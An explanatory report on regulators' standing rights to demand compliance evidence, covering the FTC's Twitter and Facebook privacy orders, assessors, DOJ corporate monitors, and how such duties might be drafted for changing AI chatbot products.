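# Continuing regulator demands to show compliance, and their use for AI systems

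## What continuing demands are and how they differ from periodic audits

Continuing oversight lets a regulator, or an agent working for it, require a company to produce evidence of compliance at any time during a set term. It usually starts with a settlement, in which a company accused of breaking the law accepts terms rather than fight the charge. One of those terms is a duty to answer the regulator's questions for years afterwards. A periodic audit, the more familiar way to check a company, has a fixed scope, takes place once or at set intervals, and ends with a report. US agencies have written continuing duties into settlements with social media companies and, more recently, with companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), whose products can change many times between audits.

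A 2022 order against Twitter, now called X, gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a typical power of this sort. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the US, had accused Twitter of targeting advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, any representative of the agency can send the company a written request without filing a new lawsuit or getting a judge's permission. Within fourteen days, the company must submit the requested information under penalty of perjury, produce records for inspection, and appear for depositions (questioning under oath outside a courtroom). The order lasts twenty years, and a later court complaint alleging a violation can restart that term.

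The FTC can also demand information from companies that have not settled with it. Its consumer protection bureau can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels documents, testimony or written answers (FTC, 2025). Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also order a company to file a special report, even without an enforcement purpose. It used that power on companies that run AI companion chatbots, with questions reaching back to January 2022. The recipient of either demand can petition to narrow or cancel it, and if the recipient still refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it. The Twitter order has no petition step. Ignoring a letter sent under it already violates a final order, and each violation carries a civil penalty. A federal court sets that penalty, so a judge reviews the request only after a refusal.

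X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which asks the FTC to end the order, calls this a "standing subpoena power". The label is fair, even though the company has good reason to stress the power's breadth. The order requires requests to be for monitoring compliance but doesn't limit how many the agency may send.

### The legal forms and the people who check

A consent order is an order that an agency itself issues and a company accepts to settle charges, usually without admitting them. At the FTC, the company signs a consent agreement and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. If the Commission accepts the agreement, it normally takes public comment for thirty days and then decides whether to make the order final. The government enforces the order by suing for penalties. The FTC's default term for such orders is twenty years, according to *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*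 (Villafranco, 2026), a law firm's comment on X Corp.'s petition.

The parties to a consent decree also negotiate its terms, but a judge enters them as a court order. The Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023), a chapter of the manual for the department's lawyers, contrasts the decree with a settlement agreement, which the parties sign out of court. If a party breaks a decree, the department can file a motion for contempt in the existing case, whereas it has to start a lawsuit for breach of contract if a party breaks a settlement agreement. A settlement agreement lasts as long as its parties specify. According to Villafranco, the FTC's orders in federal court have no end date by default.

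One settlement can combine these forms, as Twitter's did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) imposed a $150 million penalty, and in it Twitter consented to the FTC replacing its 2011 order with a new one. Twitter and the government agreed on the terms, a magistrate judge signed the court's order, and the court kept jurisdiction to interpret and enforce it. The Justice Department, like the FTC, can also request sworn information about many of the reports and certifications Twitter must file, and Twitter has fourteen days to respond.

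Some settlements provide for a monitor, an outside person or firm that watches the company's compliance for a term and reports to the authority. This arrangement is called a monitorship. The monitor assesses compliance, and the authority or the court enforces it. With police departments in mind, the Department of Justice recommends renewable terms of two or three years for monitors and a hearing within five years on whether to end the decree. A company's monitorship runs for the term set in its own settlement.

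An assessor has the narrower job of testing the company's compliance program at intervals, and cannot fine the company or order it to change anything. The company hires the assessor, though under the Twitter order an FTC official must approve the choice and can refuse it at their sole discretion. The company must obtain assessments throughout the order's basic twenty-year term.

Supervision gives public officials more power than any of these arrangements. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines it as strong information-gathering powers combined with discretion to act on what officials learn. Bank supervisors, his main example, review internal documents, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Their power comes from legislation rather than a settlement, and it has no fixed end date.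 Wills proposes the same for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

By that definition, the Twitter order gives the FTC about half of what supervision involves. Staff can ask about almost anything related to the order, but the order does not let them hold back a product because an answer worries them.

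### Two ways of checking, and orders that use both

| | Continuing oversight | Periodic audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the check | The regulator or its agent, whenever a question arises | A date or event fixed in advance; the company often hires the auditor |
| Scope | Anything related to the order; each request sets its own questions | Criteria that the parties settle before the work begins |
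| Notice | Short and irregular, such as fourteen days under the Twitter order | Long; the company may know the dates years ahead |
| Access | Sworn answers, internal records and testimony | Documents, samples, tests and interviews within the agreed scope |
| Duration | The whole of a set term, often many years | The period under review; the check ends with the report |
| Consequence of failure | Refusing to answer breaks the order and can bring penalties or contempt | The auditor reports a finding; any penalty depends on a separate duty and a further decision |

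The FTC's orders include both periodic audits and continuing demands. Under the Twitter order, an assessor covers the first year and then each two-year period, and has sixty days after each period ends to finish. A safeguard that failed in the first week of a two-year period might therefore not appear in an assessment for about 26 months. Other duties in the order shorten that delay. The company must report a data breach that affects 250 or more users within thirty days of discovering it. A senior manager must certify compliance every year. Before the company launches any new or modified product that handles personal information, it must assess the privacy and security risks. It must also keep records that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance, which are probably the most useful thing a regulator could request in a demand letter.

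Even the scheduled part of the order depends on the FTC making requests. Twitter had to send the agency its first assessment, but unless the agency directs otherwise, the company keeps later ones on file and hands them over within ten days of a request. The assessor must supply the supporting documents on the same deadline and cannot withhold them as privileged or as trade secrets. If the FTC stopped making requests, it would still receive certifications and breach reports, but no further assessments.

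The FTC's (2019) settlement with Facebook has a similar mixture. It requires assessments every two years and quarterly certifications, and it lets the FTC use the discovery tools of the federal courts. This order also lasts twenty years.

Under the Twitter order, if the company revises a safeguard during an assessment period, the assessor must judge the revised version for the time it was in effect and explain its basis separately. This is workable for a login procedure that changes twice in two years, but a developer that adjusted a safety filter every week would leave the assessor with about a hundred versions to judge, most of them no longer running.

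### What changes in an AI system after release

An AI product such as a chatbot is an assembly of parts, and its developer can alter most of them while the product keeps the same name:

- Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. Further training changes them, and can shift behavior that the developer had no intention of touching.
- System instructions, the text that a developer places ahead of each conversation to steer the model. An employee can rewrite them in minutes, with no training at all.
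- Safety filters, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Moving a filter's threshold changes how much harmful material it lets through and how much harmless material it blocks.
- Connected tools, such as web search or access to a user's email. With them, a model that could only produce text can take actions.
- The routing of requests between models. A product may send easy questions to a cheap model and difficult or sensitive ones to another, and the developer can change the rule.

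A report on one version describes one combination of these parts, and a change in routing alone can make it out of date. In an invented example, a product runs on two models. The larger one gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of dangerous requests, and the smaller one to 10 percent. If the router sends nine-tenths of those requests to the larger model, the product fails on 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percent of them. If the developer later splits the traffic evenly to save money, the failure rate rises to 5.5 percent. An auditor's figures for each model would still be correct, but the product's failure rate would be almost three times what the auditor reported.

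The parts of an AI system also interact. A filter that caught harmful text from an older model may miss the same content when a newer model phrases it differently, and instructions that were adequate for a chatbot may not be once it can send email. Many updates have no such effect. A material update is a change large enough that earlier evidence of compliance may no longer hold, and someone who has only the old report cannot tell whether one has happened.

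Evidence of compliance can go out of date under orders already in force. *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*, by Goodman and Metrey, describes an August 2025 case in which the FTC alleged that a company had marketed its detector of AI-written content as 98 percent accurate without evidence for the figure. The final order bars such claims unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, and adds several years of compliance and recordkeeping duties. But an accuracy figure applies only to the version of the detector that was tested and the texts used in the test. If the developer retrains the detector, or if the AI models whose writing it tries to detect change, the earlier evidence may no longer support the claim.

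### The question of knowledge and cost

When does a standing right to ask produce better knowledge of a changing system than a scheduled review, and at what cost?

A regulator with a standing right to demand evidence of compliance can ask about an update in the week it appears, without waiting for the next audit, and can raise issues nobody anticipated when planning it. A company that cannot predict the next question also has less opportunity to prepare for it. But the regulator has to learn that something changed, whereas a scheduled audit goes ahead whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The regulator also needs staff who can frame the questions and understand the answers.

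Continuing demands and periodic audits also differ in the quality of the evidence they produce. The FTC's Twitter order forbids an assessor from basing any finding primarily on management's assertions. A sworn reply to a demand letter is a management assertion made under threat of a perjury charge. It becomes stronger evidence only when the letter also demands the underlying records or the regulator tests the claim itself. Embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, is one proposed way to get both timely evidence and independent testing.

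Wills concedes that supervision has several drawbacks, which also apply to a standing demand right. Officials may become too deferential to the company or use their discretion arbitrarily, and the information they can reach may make them a target for hackers. X Corp. alleges that the FTC acted arbitrarily by using demand letters to question it about speech on the platform. The company also says that it has answered more than two hundred letters since its change of ownership in October 2022, and that the order has cost it close to $17 million. That figure covers the whole order, so it doesn't show how much the letters cost.

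## Writing the duties: the Facebook privacy orders

How much a regulator can learn from a demand letter depends heavily on which records the order already requires the company to keep. A process duty requires the company to take a step, such as reviewing a product before launch, and a record of that step is enough to prove compliance. An outcome duty requires a result, such as no app receiving data that a user had restricted, and proving compliance means finding out what happened to users. The FTC included both kinds of duty in its two privacy orders against Facebook (now Meta). The second order resulted from the government's allegation that Facebook began breaking the first within months.

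### The 2012 order

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out the original charges. Facebook let users restrict information to audiences such as "Friends Only", but apps that those friends used could still receive it. A horoscope app could access a user's photos and employment details, which it didn't need. Facebook also shared user information with advertisers after promising not to, and left photos accessible after users deleted their accounts.

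Facebook settled without admitting the violations. Under the order, it could not misrepresent how private users' information was, and it needed their express consent before sharing information in ways that materially exceeded their settings. It also had to run a written privacy program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and to have an outside professional assess the program every two years for twenty years. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented. He questioned whether the order covered "all representations made in the Facebook environment", according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's note *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement*.

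The settlement included no fine. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who wanted one that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the original violations, but that Facebook could face them if it broke the order.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes what followed. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy settings page that friends could pass a user's information to apps. About four months after the order took effect, it removed the warning but kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop giving developers data about their users' friends, but existing apps kept their access for another year, and dozens of favored developers kept theirs under private arrangements, some until June 2018. The complaint also alleges that Facebook implied to about 60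 million users that facial recognition was off unless they turned it on, although it was on by default for them.

Five of the complaint's six counts allege violations of the order. Four of those rest on the order's ban on misrepresentation. The other concerns the privacy program and is more useful to anyone drafting an order. Facebook did not screen developers before giving them data. It relied on punishing those who broke its rules, and it allegedly let a developer's financial value influence the punishment. It did not tell its outside assessor about this practice, and none of the assessments mentioned it. When Facebook investigated in 2018, it could not determine where most of the data had gone. The company had a privacy program and the assessments took place, but neither gave the FTC the information it needed.

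### What the 2019 settlement added to the penalty

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a civil penalty of $5 billion. The previous record for a penalty won on the FTC's behalf was $168 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), which had to approve the deal. The government said the penalty worked out to $5.56 per violation, which implies about 900 million violations. The parties agreed that it was nearly a quarter of Facebook's after-tax profit for 2018.

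The lasting part of the settlement is a new order, the *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which the FTC issued in April 2020 after the court's approval. The order begins with direct rules. It keeps the ban on misrepresentation and the consent rule, bars Facebook from targeting ads with phone numbers that users had supplied for account security, and requires certain users' consent before Facebook creates face-recognition templates of them. The rest of the order is mostly duties to review, record, report and answer.

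| Part of the order | Key words | Evidence it produces | Process or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rules (I–VI) | "shall not misrepresent" | Little by itself; someone must compare Facebook's statements with its conduct | Mostly outcome |
| Privacy program (VII) | "comprehensive privacy program" | Yearly risk assessments, lists of safeguards, test results | Mostly process; the tests may show outcomes |
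| Product review (VII.E.2) | "each new or modified product, service, or practice" | A decision record for each review, longer statements for material risks, quarterly reports | Process |
| Assessments (VIII) | "identify any gaps or weaknesses" | An outside report on each two-year period | Process, with some testing of results |
| Incident reports (IX) | "500 or more Users" | Causes, types of data and number of users affected | Outcome |
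| Board committee (X) | "at least four regularly-scheduled meetings each year" | Briefings that show what directors knew | Process |
| Certifications (XI) | "not aware of any material noncompliance" | Signed statements, quarterly and yearly | Process |
| Record-keeping (XIV) | "the specific data fields to which access was granted" | Logs, complaints, screenshots, internal doubts | Material for judging either |
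| Monitoring (XV) | "without further leave of court" | Sworn answers, documents, testimony, undercover tests | Either, depending on the question |

The 2012 order required a program "reasonably designed" to protect privacy, while the new one requires a program that "protects" it. Read alone, the new wording requires Facebook to achieve an outcome, but the order then lists the steps Facebook must take "to satisfy this requirement", such as assessing risks, training staff and testing safeguards every year. If Facebook took every step and users' data still leaked, a court would have to decide whether it had complied. One step is to record any known alternative that would have reduced a risk, with the reasons for not adopting it, so the FTC can ask for a list of protections that the company considered and declined. Another is to punish developers "based solely on the severity, nature, and impact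 of the violation", the developer's history or malice, and the law. This directly addresses the allegation about financial value, and investigators can test compliance by comparing how Facebook treated a large advertiser and a small one.

Before launching a product, Facebook must assess the privacy risks, the safeguards, and whether users have had enough notice and, where necessary, given consent. If the risk is material, Facebook must write a longer document, called a Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, material changes in data sharing, and anything directed at minors or involving health information. Every quarter the compliance officers send the statements and a list of all decisions to the chief executive and the assessor, and the FTC can have a copy on request. However, the clause does not stop Facebook from launching a product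 that did badly in its review. The required product descriptions also cover only products that were "ultimately implemented". The list of decisions should show any rejections, but the FTC would have little detail about the rejected products, even though products stopped by a review would be good evidence that the reviews matter.

The chief executive (the order names Mark Zuckerberg) and the compliance officers must sign each certification. The quarterly certification covers the privacy program, and the annual one covers the whole order. Starting on the order's first anniversary, both are due within 45 days of the end of a quarter. A false certification can bring personal civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC. Zuckerberg may rely "solely" on his own knowledge, his subordinates' certifications and summaries of the reviews and incidents, so an incorrect certification will often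 be an honest mistake.

Incident reports come closest to direct evidence of harm. Facebook must file one with the FTC and the assessor within thirty days, and update it every thirty days until it has finished investigating and fixing the problem. The order defines an incident more narrowly than the agency's announcement, which said the duty applied when the data of 500 or more users "has been compromised". Under the order, an outside party must have obtained or used the data, or probably done so, in violation of the Platform Terms, Facebook's own rules for outsiders who receive user data. That would probably exclude an employee snooping on private messages or a bug that showed private posts to strangers. Because Facebook writes the Platform Terms, it could narrow the duty by permitting more. The thirty days for the first report also start only when Facebook "has verified or otherwise confirmed"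 the incident, so a slow investigation delays the report.

The board committee consists of directors from outside management. It hears from managers every quarter, meets the assessor without them, and must agree before Facebook removes the assessor or a compliance officer. The assessments follow the same two-year cycle as Twitter's, but Facebook must send each one to the FTC within ten days of completion unless the agency directs otherwise. Facebook must also disclose all material facts to the assessor, which the assessment clause of the 2012 order did not require.

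Under the 2012 order, Facebook could discard consumer complaints after six months. The alleged deception began in December 2012 and the FTC announced its investigation in March 2018, so Facebook could lawfully have discarded most complaints from those years by then. The new order requires Facebook to create records for twenty years and keep each for five. For every outside party that receives user data, the records must show which data fields it could access, on what dates and for what declared purpose. Facebook must also keep screenshots of its privacy settings. An investigator could compare the two to check whether an app received data that a setting appeared to protect.

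The monitoring part lets the FTC obtain all of this material. Written requests work as they do under the Twitter order, with the same fourteen-day deadline. The FTC may also use the discovery rules for federal lawsuits, without first asking a judge, to send formal written questions and requests to admit or deny particular facts, and to subpoena outsiders. The subpoenas could be important because an app developer may hold the only record of what it did with users' data. The Justice Department has the same monitoring rights under the stipulated court order.

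FTC staff may also pose as consumers. An investigator can test whether a privacy setting works by restricting an account to friends and checking what an app receives, rather than relying on anything Facebook has written. Interviews with employees are less certain, since each employee has to agree and may bring a lawyer. The law firm Kelley Drye (2019) pointed out that the FTC's settlement with the credit bureau Equifax that same week gave employees an email hotline for complaints to the agency, and that Facebook's settlement has nothing similar.

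### The commissioners' disagreement and the court's approval

The FTC approved the settlement by a vote of three to two. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, defended the new duties as "speed bumps" for a chief executive who liked to move fast. She argued that the FTC could not remove Zuckerberg, but that the order ended his power to decide alone how Facebook handled data. She said the order did little to limit the company's data collection because relief in an enforcement action has to address the violations alleged, and general rules about what companies may collect are for Congress to write. Kelley Drye reported that Commissioner Noah Phillips told CNN he was "absolutely certain" the deal was better than anything the agency could have won in court.

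Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to harvest "as long as it creates a paper trail". He applied the order to Facebook's existing plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The order would not prevent the integration or require users' consent to it. Facebook would have to identify the risks, describe its consent procedure "if any", and explain which safeguards it had decided against. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. He added that the assessor has to judge whether the program is effective without any benchmark. Executives who certify a company's accounts, by contrast, can measure them against accounting standards.

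The seatbelt comparison is a little unfair to the order as a whole, because its rules on phone numbers and facial recognition are real restrictions. Chopra concedes in a footnote that such provisions are meaningful, though aimed at particular lapses. But he reads the product review requirement correctly. A completed review is not evidence that users are safer, though Wilson's argument about legal limits may explain why the FTC settled for one. Common Dreams (2019) made a similar criticism, that Facebook could comply with its own privacy policies and still change them whenever it liked. The consent rule limits that freedom only when Facebook shares data beyond a user's settings.

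Chopra thought even less of the board committee, which cannot veto any management decision, including a product launch. Its members do have real protection, because removing one for good-faith committee work takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 percent, so he could not do it alone.

Both dissenters would rather have gone to court than accept these terms. Chopra complained that the majority had cited no deposition of Zuckerberg, and that the settlement released Facebook from every earlier violation of the 2012 order, including ones the FTC didn't know about. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote that she was "skeptical that its terms will have a meaningful disciplining effect". NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019) reports that she wanted the agency to sue both the company and Zuckerberg.

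Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on April 23, 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning", but he could legally consider only whether the deal was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, without assuming that the government had proved its case. Advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the penalty was too low and the duties too weak. Kelly answered that he might have chosen different remedies after a trial, and that the adequacy of privacy law was largely a matter for Congress. He also noted that outsiders cannot enforce an FTC order, so if Facebook answers a request badly, only the government can act on it. He therefore found the settlement lawful without deciding whether its clauses protect anyone. The FTC set out to tighten the order in 2023, and its case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a Commission decision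 on its authority to modify the order.

### Rewriting the product clause for a chatbot

Kelly praised the order for defining its key terms in detail, but "modified" is not among them. A social network may be able to live with that gap. For a chatbot, the word decides how much work the clause creates. Suppose a settlement has to control the risk that a chatbot encourages self-harm, and the drafter starts from the Facebook wording:

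> Before implementing each new or modified product, service, or practice, the Company shall assess the risk that the chatbot encourages self-harm and document its safeguards.

This wording is too broad, because correcting a typo in the system instructions modifies the product. A developer that makes twenty changes a week would have to write more than a thousand reviews a year, and its staff would soon be filling them in from a template. An urgent repair to a safety filter would have to wait for its review. The wording is also too narrow, because it covers only what the company implements. If the developer rents its model, the supplier could alter it without triggering a review. And as at Facebook, the developer could launch once the review was finished, whatever the findings.

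Replacing "each new or modified product" with "each new model" would get rid of most of the paperwork. But it would leave out changes to instructions, filters, tools and routing, and let the company avoid a review by calling a new model an update. A better draft keeps the Facebook order's combination of a light check for everything and a full report for serious risks, and adds a limit on the result:

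> (a) The Company shall run the agreed test on the complete chatbot as changed before any change to its model, instructions, filters, tools or routing reaches users.
>
> (b) The Company shall not release a change if the chatbot fails more than 3 percent of the test.
>
> (c) If the failure rate is more than half a percentage point above that of the version being replaced, the Company shall complete a written review before release.
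>
> (d) If a change only adds restrictions, the Company may release it before testing it, but shall test it within 72 hours.
>
> (e) The Company shall also run the test every week, whether or not it has changed anything.

Paragraph (a) applies when a change "reaches users" because companies often test changes on a small share of users first, and one percent of a billion users is ten million people. Paragraph (b) is the outcome duty that Chopra found missing at Facebook. Paragraph (e) covers changes by a supplier, but with a delay of up to a week.

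How well the half-point trigger in (c) works depends on the size of the test. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 2 percent and each test uses 1,000 freshly drawn prompts. Chance alone would then push the measured rate up by more than half a point in about one comparison in five, so a thousand harmless changes would produce roughly 200 needless reviews. With 10,000 prompts per test, there would be five or six needless reviews. Even with a perfect test, (c) would miss a gradual rise in failures. Two successive changes could each add 0.4 points, taking the rate from 2 to 2.8 percent, without triggering a review or reaching the limit in (b). Comparing each change with the last version that had a written review would fix that.

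The exception in (d) needs more work. A new filter that blocked every mention of suicide would "only add restrictions", so the company could release it untested. For up to 72 hours, the chatbot might refuse to give a crisis line's number to someone who asked for it. The drafter could limit the exception to filters that don't block such requests, or could both count a refusal to help as a failure in the agreed test and shorten the 72-hour period.

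## Choosing and paying the outside checker

The redrafted chatbot clause relies on an "agreed test" but doesn't specify who runs it. If the developer runs it, the regulator gets the failure rate from the party that a high rate would hurt most. US agencies usually address this by making the company hire an outsider, such as the FTC's assessor or the Justice Department's corporate monitor. But the outsider also depends on the company, which normally proposes the candidates and pays the bill.

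### The assessor and the monitor

A company usually gets a corporate monitor at the end of a criminal case. The company may plead guilty, or it may sign a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company keeps its promises. Or it may sign a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file no charges. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets the current rules for monitors in cases handled by the Justice Department's Criminal Division.

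| | Assessor under Facebook's 2019 order | Monitor under the May 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The company | The company, which names three to five candidates and its favorite |
| Who approves | The FTC, which can also remove the assessor | Prosecutors, a standing committee and the Deputy Attorney General's office |
| Who pays | The company | The company, within a budget that the Criminal Division approves |
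| What the checker may see | All material facts, plus whatever its own sampling and testing turn up | Whatever the agreement's scope covers |
| Who receives the findings | The FTC, the company and its board's privacy committee | The company and the Criminal Division |
| Whether the public sees them | Redacted versions of earlier assessments are public | Usually not |

Selecting a monitor takes up to sixty business days. Prosecutors interview the company's candidates and recommend one to the standing committee, whose four members include an ethics official. Candidates must not have worked for the company in the previous two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years afterwards. If the company keeps proposing unsuitable people, prosecutors can draw up their own list.

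These rules deal well with a monitor who hopes for a job at the company, but less well with one who hopes for another monitorship. Another company's lawyers will have to put that monitor on their list of candidates, and a reputation for long and expensive investigations probably doesn't help. Prosecutors may favor a thorough candidate, but they usually choose from names the company has already found acceptable.

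### How the assessments of Facebook missed the data sharing

In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that about 270,000 people installed. Apps could then also collect data on their users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on as many as 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, but most of the public didn't hear about it until March 2018.

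The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy program during these years. An early assessment found that the program met or exceeded the 2012 order's requirements, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. PwC also reached a favorable conclusion for the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook discovered the transfer. When the affair became public, Facebook said it had since strengthened its protections around outside apps, and Courthouse News wrote that the audit "appeared to bolster" the claim.

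In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, explains how a company could pass such an assessment. She studied the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments. Both companies had chosen an attestation, a type of audit in which management writes statements about its privacy program, known as assertions, and selects the criteria for judging them. The auditor then looks for evidence that the assertions are true. A security expert whom Gray quotes compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

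Google's assessment essentially consisted of seven points, including that the company had a written privacy program, employees working on it, and procedures for addressing risks. PwC confirmed, for example, that Google had published a privacy policy, trained some employees and given managers a form to complete when a privacy problem arose. It said it had "independently tested" every control, but auditors can use "test" to mean asking an employee whether management's statement is correct. Gray contrasts checking that a company's policy requires strong passwords with trying to open an account using a weak one.

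An assessor at Facebook could have done the equivalent of trying the weak password by checking what an app received from a restricted account, as FTC investigators may now do. This would have exposed the sharing of friends' data, but not that Kogan passed the data on, because that happened outside Facebook's systems. To find that, the assessor would have needed to follow the data to its recipients, and Gray saw no sign that either company had mapped where users' information went. She cites former Facebook employee Sandy Parakilas, who told *The Guardian* that he had urged executives in 2011 and 2012 to use the company's contractual right to audit outside developers. An assessor who asked staff about weaknesses, instead of asking them to confirm assertions, might have heard the same warning.

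The scope of the assessments was another weakness. The public version of Google's first assessment covered search, email, YouTube and everything else in 22 pages. It did not mention the FTC's case over Google's tracking of Safari users, although it covered the same period. A later assessment excluded the phone maker Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it. A broad reading of Facebook's order could have had a similar effect. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes Facebook's argument that phone makers with special access to user data were "service providers", which the order exempted.

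Gray had only redacted documents to work with, so she could not rule out that the hidden pages described better tests. The contracts between PwC and its clients were also confidential. Her view of the Facebook assessments, though, fits the government's 2019 allegation that they missed the company's lenient treatment of valuable developers. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor who studied the assessments before Gray did, also found that policymakers mistook them for formal audits, according to an abstract that PogoWasRight reposted.

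The FTC could have investigated further itself. Gray notes that the orders required the companies to keep material that called their compliance into question and to answer the agency's inquiries within ten days. She also argues that the agency could have rejected attestations outright, though the orders did not define "assessment" and a court might have interpreted that omission in the companies' favor. A favorable assessment can also make it harder for the regulator to act against a company. In a 2015 case against the identity-protection company LifeLock, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in dissent that the FTC should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. Gray wanted the agency to announce that an assessment does not protect a company from enforcement.

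The 2019 order addresses part of this criticism. According to the FTC, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. But Facebook still pays the assessor, and there is still no outside benchmark, which Chopra had criticized. Gray had proposed that the FTC hire and direct assessors at the company's expense. That would make them more independent of the company but not of the FTC, and Ernst & Young's later testimony about its work on Twitter suggested that the FTC may also want a particular answer.

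### The Justice Department's changing view of monitors

In 2007 five makers of artificial hips and knees settled federal allegations that they had paid kickbacks to surgeons. The prosecutor, Chris Christie, chose a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, to monitor one of the companies, Zimmer. Christie had once worked under Ashcroft. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million for eighteen months' work. Zimmer's agreement ended on schedule in March 2009 and prosecutors dropped the charge, so by the Justice Department's usual measure the monitorship succeeded.

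By then the fee had caused a scandal, and in March 2008 Craig Morford, the acting Deputy Attorney General, had issued the department's first general guidance on corporate monitors. He told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits to the company and the public against the cost and the effect on the business. He also required each part of the department to have a committee, including an ethics adviser, consider candidates. Under his rules the head of the Criminal Division cannot select or veto a monitor alone.

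The Criminal Division added its own memos in 2009, 2018 and 2023. In the last of these, *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Polite (2023) told prosecutors to start with no presumption for or against a monitor. They were to consider ten factors, according to a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, and apply the qualification rules for monitors to the whole monitoring team.

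Galeotti, who headed the division in May 2025, replaced those memos but kept Morford's two considerations. He reduced the question of need to four tests:

- Could the company commit a serious crime again, in a way that would significantly affect US interests? His examples include sanctions evasion, foreign bribery, healthcare fraud and support for drug cartels.
- Can another regulator supervise the company well enough? If so, it needs no monitor, although a record of crimes under that regulator's supervision counts the other way.
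- How good are the compliance program and culture when the case settles? New leaders, discipline for those involved and the voluntary use of outside experts all reduce the need.
- Has the company tested its controls, and have they been in place long enough to show that they work?

These tests would fit an AI developer awkwardly. A chatbot that harmed its users would not obviously belong with the examples in the first test. The developer may have no primary regulator, which favors a monitor under the second test. The fourth test depends on a control staying the same long enough to be shown to work, and a safety filter that changes every week may never do so. A prosecutor would have to judge the company's testing process instead of the latest filter's record.

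Galeotti's cost controls respond to bills like Zimmer's. Every agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the whole term with the first work plan, then an updated estimate before each phase, and cannot begin a phase until the division approves its estimate. Any increase requires written approval and a showing that the extra work is necessary. The total cost must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the company's profits and its present size and risk. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent overreach by the monitor. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the cost limits and the regular meetings among the memo's main changes.

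Because of these approvals, a monitor who finds an unexpected problem may have to explain why it matters before investigating it fully, and the company will be present when the three parties discuss the work. A monitor of AI systems might need to test an unplanned release within days, so a budget reserved for such releases would be safer than requesting approval each time.

The department has since moved further from monitors. After the May 2025 memo, it ended some existing monitorships early and kept others, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025). In March 2026 it adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that a company that discloses its own misconduct and fully cooperates will not get a monitor. Companies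 in a second tier, which do not qualify to escape charges altogether, also avoid a monitor and receive a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the guideline range, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Prosecutors keep their discretion in the remaining cases.

With fewer monitors, government staff do more of the checking. Appel (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Section would oversee companies' compliance with criminal settlements (*Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*). The department's new fraud division will also encourage tips from insiders, one of the sources Gray wanted the FTC and its assessors to use.

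In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind it, urged these companies to "monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". This encourages companies to find an outside checker before they are in trouble, but it does not require inspections. The department also stressed that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

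### Whether monitors reduce repeat offenses

Biomet, another of the five companies in the 2007 settlements, shows how hard this is to tell. It completed that monitorship, then settled foreign bribery charges in 2012 and took on a compliance monitor again. In 2017 the company, by then part of Zimmer Biomet, settled allegations that it had kept using a Brazilian distributor known to have paid bribes, and it received another monitor. The earlier monitors didn't prevent every later problem, but they had different tasks, and nobody knows what Biomet would have done without them.

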